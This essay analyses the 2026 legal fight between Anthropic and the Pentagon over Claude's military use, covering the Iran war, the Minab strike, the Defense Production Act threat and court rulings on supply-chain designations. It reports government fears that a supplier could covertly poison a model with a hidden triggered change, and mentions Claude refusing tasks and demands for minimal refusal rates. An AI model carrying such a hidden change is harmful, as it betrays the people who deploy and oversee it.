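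Another document contained a request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then retracted the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. The Pentagon seems at least to have asked for models that would rarely refuse. The Intercept concludes that OpenAI's deal allows anything the government considers legal. That is a fair reading of the published weapons clause, but it fits the amended surveillance clause less well, because that clause restricts a use of purchased data that is otherwise legal.

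### Claude and the war in Iran

Other critics think Anthropic's red lines rule out too little. On 28 February the United States went to war with Iran. US Central Command used Claude as part of Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. The command said it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. On the first day a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. By June the Pentagon was investigating the strike but had not publicly claimed responsibility, according to *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026).

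Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". He said the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. When Chang asked whether he was comfortable with Claude helping the military to kill more people more quickly, he said that he wanted the United States to be stronger and that "you have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers". This was consistent with his February statement that Anthropic would refuse two kinds of use but would not judge individual operations.

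This position is hard to defend after Minab. Amodei said he thought the principle that humans make the decision had been followed. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection is right, and it applies to both red lines because Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude. Amnesty International USA accused Amodei of being quick to shift blame to an unnamed "human".

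The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* went further and described the attacks as the work of lethal autonomous weapons. If people approved the targets, as Amodei says, that uses the term too loosely. The more serious worry is that approval may mean very little at such speed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of military AI, warned that human decisions could become a "rubber stamp". Shanahan, who had called Anthropic's red lines reasonable in February, feared that officers would use the time AI saved them to make more decisions instead of better ones.

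Central Command's figures work out to roughly 340 targets a day. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review was careful without knowing how many people checked the targets and for how long. Meeting Anthropic's red line would not show that it was careful either, because the red line requires a human in the loop but does not specify how much time or information that person must have. The wording of Directive 3000.09 is arguably better on this point, since it at least calls for an "appropriate" level of judgment.

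## Could the government lawfully do what Hegseth threatened?

The government could lawfully do only part of what Hegseth threatened. The D.C. Circuit has held that he could exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Lin has held that he could not do so under section 3252, an older statute that applies only to the Pentagon. Government lawyers concede that no law let him forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. No court has tested the Defense Production Act (DPA) threat, because nobody invoked the act. It might have let the Pentagon take the existing Claude without the two red lines, but it probably would not have let the Pentagon make Anthropic retrain the model.

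### The Defense Production Act

A day after Hegseth made the threat, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed it in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). He thought the government had a serious legal argument under the Act, although he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I of the act, which contains two powers. The first puts the government's orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. Agencies use it regularly, including for software, but mostly to get the same product sooner, and Hegseth already had Claude. The second lets the president force a company to accept a contract. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War,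 and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Judges have therefore had little chance to define its limits.

Rozenshtein thought the answer depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude under a contract without the red lines, the government could say it was asking for the same software on different terms. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service, that it sells Claude to nobody without them, and that the act does not clearly let the president order a product the company doesn't offer. Federal regulations help Anthropic a little. By default, a company may reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", and both red lines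 had been in every version of Anthropic's government terms. But the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, can override that default. Rozenshtein thought neither side was sure to win, and that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

The Pentagon could also have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards, which looks much more like demanding a new product. The government could argue that the act allows this because its definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been reluctant to find vast powers in ambiguous statutes, and had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to grant a power that Congress had withheld. The FBI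 was relying on a weaker statute, so the comparison is limited. Anthropic could also argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that forcing it to undo them would violate its freedom of speech. The courts have not settled that question.

In February Hegseth was asking only for new contract terms, so the government would have started with its stronger legal argument. If Claude had then refused some tasks under the new contract, as the commercial model did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Pentagon would have had to rely on its weaker argument.

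The act carries criminal penalties for disobedience, so it would have been risky for Anthropic to defy even an order with a doubtful legal basis. Rozenshtein expected the company to comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. He pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's mind. Republicans had called it "overreach" when President Biden used another part of the act merely to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests.

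Congress had extended the DPA through September 2026, so it was in force when Hegseth made the threat. A new order today would require another extension of the act.

### The designation of 3 March

Hegseth carried out the other threat within two business days of the deadline. On Monday 2 March, Michael produced a four-page risk assessment (the Michael memo). On Tuesday, Hegseth signed determinations under both statutes. Anthropic received formal notice on Wednesday but did not get the section 4713 determination until 19 March, ten days after it went to court, according to its appeal brief.

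Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed a red line. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the danger had grown in stages, first with Anthropic's contract terms and the "approval role" it had supposedly claimed, then with its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally when it questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation. The courts later disagreed about whether the contract terms or the publicity had caused the designation.

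On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael sent Amodei what appears to have been updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. He also told officials to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

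The section 3252 label had much less legal effect than Hegseth's post of 27 February suggested. Justice Department lawyers told the court that the label applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon contract, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

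Amodei wrote on 26 February that the government had never applied the label to an American company. That seems right for section 3252, since Lawfare, a site on national security law, called the designation unprecedented. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, described the 2018 act as "rarely used". The judges therefore had few earlier cases to guide them, though novelty doesn't make a designation illegal.

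### Judge Lin's ruling on section 3252

Congress wrote what became section 3252 in 2010, when it feared that suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms met this definition because they amounted to an "operational veto".

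On 27 August Judge Lin rejected that reading. She held that Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier's public position on contract terms. She was right, because a company that openly refuses a term and explains why gives the customer a chance to go elsewhere, which a saboteur would avoid.

The government's factual claims had also narrowed by then. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access a model running on Pentagon systems, and that the model does not change by itself. It also showed that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it. A week later Michael no longer made the claim about shutting Claude off. By the summer the government said it feared that Anthropic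 might "poison" a future model before delivering it.

That fear has some basis, because testers can miss a hidden change in a model if they never try the situation that triggers it. But other AI suppliers could also hide such a change, and government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only difference they could name was that officials did not trust Anthropic. They offered no evidence that the company had planned or attempted any tampering, and did not claim that the Pentagon's own audit had found any.

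Thayer objected that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that such a supplier creates. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but not evidence of a risk of sabotage.

Hegseth also skipped steps meant to make him consider the decision carefully. Section 3252 required him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. His six letters to congressional committees did not discuss this. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead.

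Section 3252 bars some court challenges when the government limits what it discloses about a designation. An earlier Lawfare analysis argued that Anthropic could get around the bar in several ways. The government eventually filed its entire record publicly.

Lin also found two violations of the Constitution. The first was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government said it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe it, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone and the private talks had stayed respectful. The posts by Trump and Hegseth, however, attacked the company's attitude and ideology, and Michael had listed its dealings with the press among his reasons.

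The second was a denial of due process, because the government designated Anthropic a security risk without first giving it notice and a chance to answer. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in which the court faulted the Pentagon for labelling the sensor maker Hesai a "Chinese military company" without such a chance. Advance notice might have mattered in Anthropic's case, since the company could have explained before the designation that it had no access to deployed models.

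The government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no authority to impose his ban on "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and military contractors. They asked Lin to assume that he hadn't meant what he wrote, but she refused. She also ruled against most of the agencies that had carried out Trump's order to stop using Claude, though Anthropic failed to show that the order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

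### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on section 4713

Hegseth had an easier definition to meet under section 4713. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and does not use the word "adversary". Challenges under section 4713 also go to a different court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit directly. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California.

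On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily suspended the section 3252 designation and the directives of 27 February, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Anthropic told Lin that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026, but that estimate covered all the government's measures, including the ban on contractors.

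In the April order, the judges also hinted at how the case would end. They traced the "impetus" for the designation to a refusal by Anthropic, according to the text published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. In an opinion joined by Judge Neomi Rao, Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, and that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. The majority also found that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

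Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress had other threats in mind. The criticism has some force, because judges often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it, and in the statute "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. On that reading, section 4713 would not cover a supplier that merely insists on its contract terms. But section 3252 already existed when Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, so Congress presumably wanted the new law to reach further.

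Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. During the oral argument in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued in dissent that Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk, but that was the majority's view, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

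The different wording of the two statutes can explain why the courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view is the ultimatum, because Hegseth told Amodei that the label would follow if Anthropic didn't accept the clause by Friday. An official who mainly wanted to punish a critic would not have offered such an easy way to avoid the label. Lin relied on a later government filing, in which the Pentagon said it feared tampering regardless of its contractual rights. She took this to mean that accepting the clause by Friday would not have saved Anthropic from the label.

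Anthropic's refusal of the clause probably did lead to the label, but it does not explain why Trump extended the punishment to agencies with no part in national security, or why he and Hegseth announced it on social media before anyone had written a risk assessment. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing on those broader measures.

### Did the two threats contradict each other?

Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Lin largely agreed, and took Hegseth's talk of the DPA as evidence that he did not really think Anthropic was an adversary that might sabotage its software.

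This is too strong as a general claim. A government can need a product and distrust the company that makes it, and it may want powers of compulsion for that reason. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would withdraw Claude in a crisis, it could sensibly have considered both forcing the company to supply the model and replacing it. The two are contradictory only if the Pentagon feared secret sabotage, because it would be reckless to make a suspected saboteur deliver more software against its will. Since section 3252 requires something like sabotage, the DPA threat did weaken the government's case before Lin. The threat matters less under section 4713 if, as the D.C. Circuit held, that law covers a wider range of risks.

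Michael's email of 4 March is stronger evidence, because it shows him hoping to sign a new contract with Anthropic two days after he called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". A contract could have settled the argument over the red lines, but it could not have removed a risk that Anthropic would commit sabotage. Lin also pointed to Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. By mid-April White House officials were discussing joint work on it with Amodei, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use it.

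### Where the cases stand in December 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the full D.C. Circuit instead of a three-judge panel. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The Hesai decision may give the judges a better reason to rehear the case, since full courts sit partly to settle conflicts between their panels.

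In California, Lin refused to delay her permanent injunction by even seven days. The government had already appealed her temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

Under the two decisions, the Pentagon may use section 4713, but not section 3252, to keep Claude out of its supply chain. Contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic. The agencies covered by Lin's ruling may not carry out Trump's order, but they may still end their contracts lawfully. Accounts differ on how far the Pentagon had gone by the summer. The Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude after the designation. But government lawyers, who are the better source on this point, told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.
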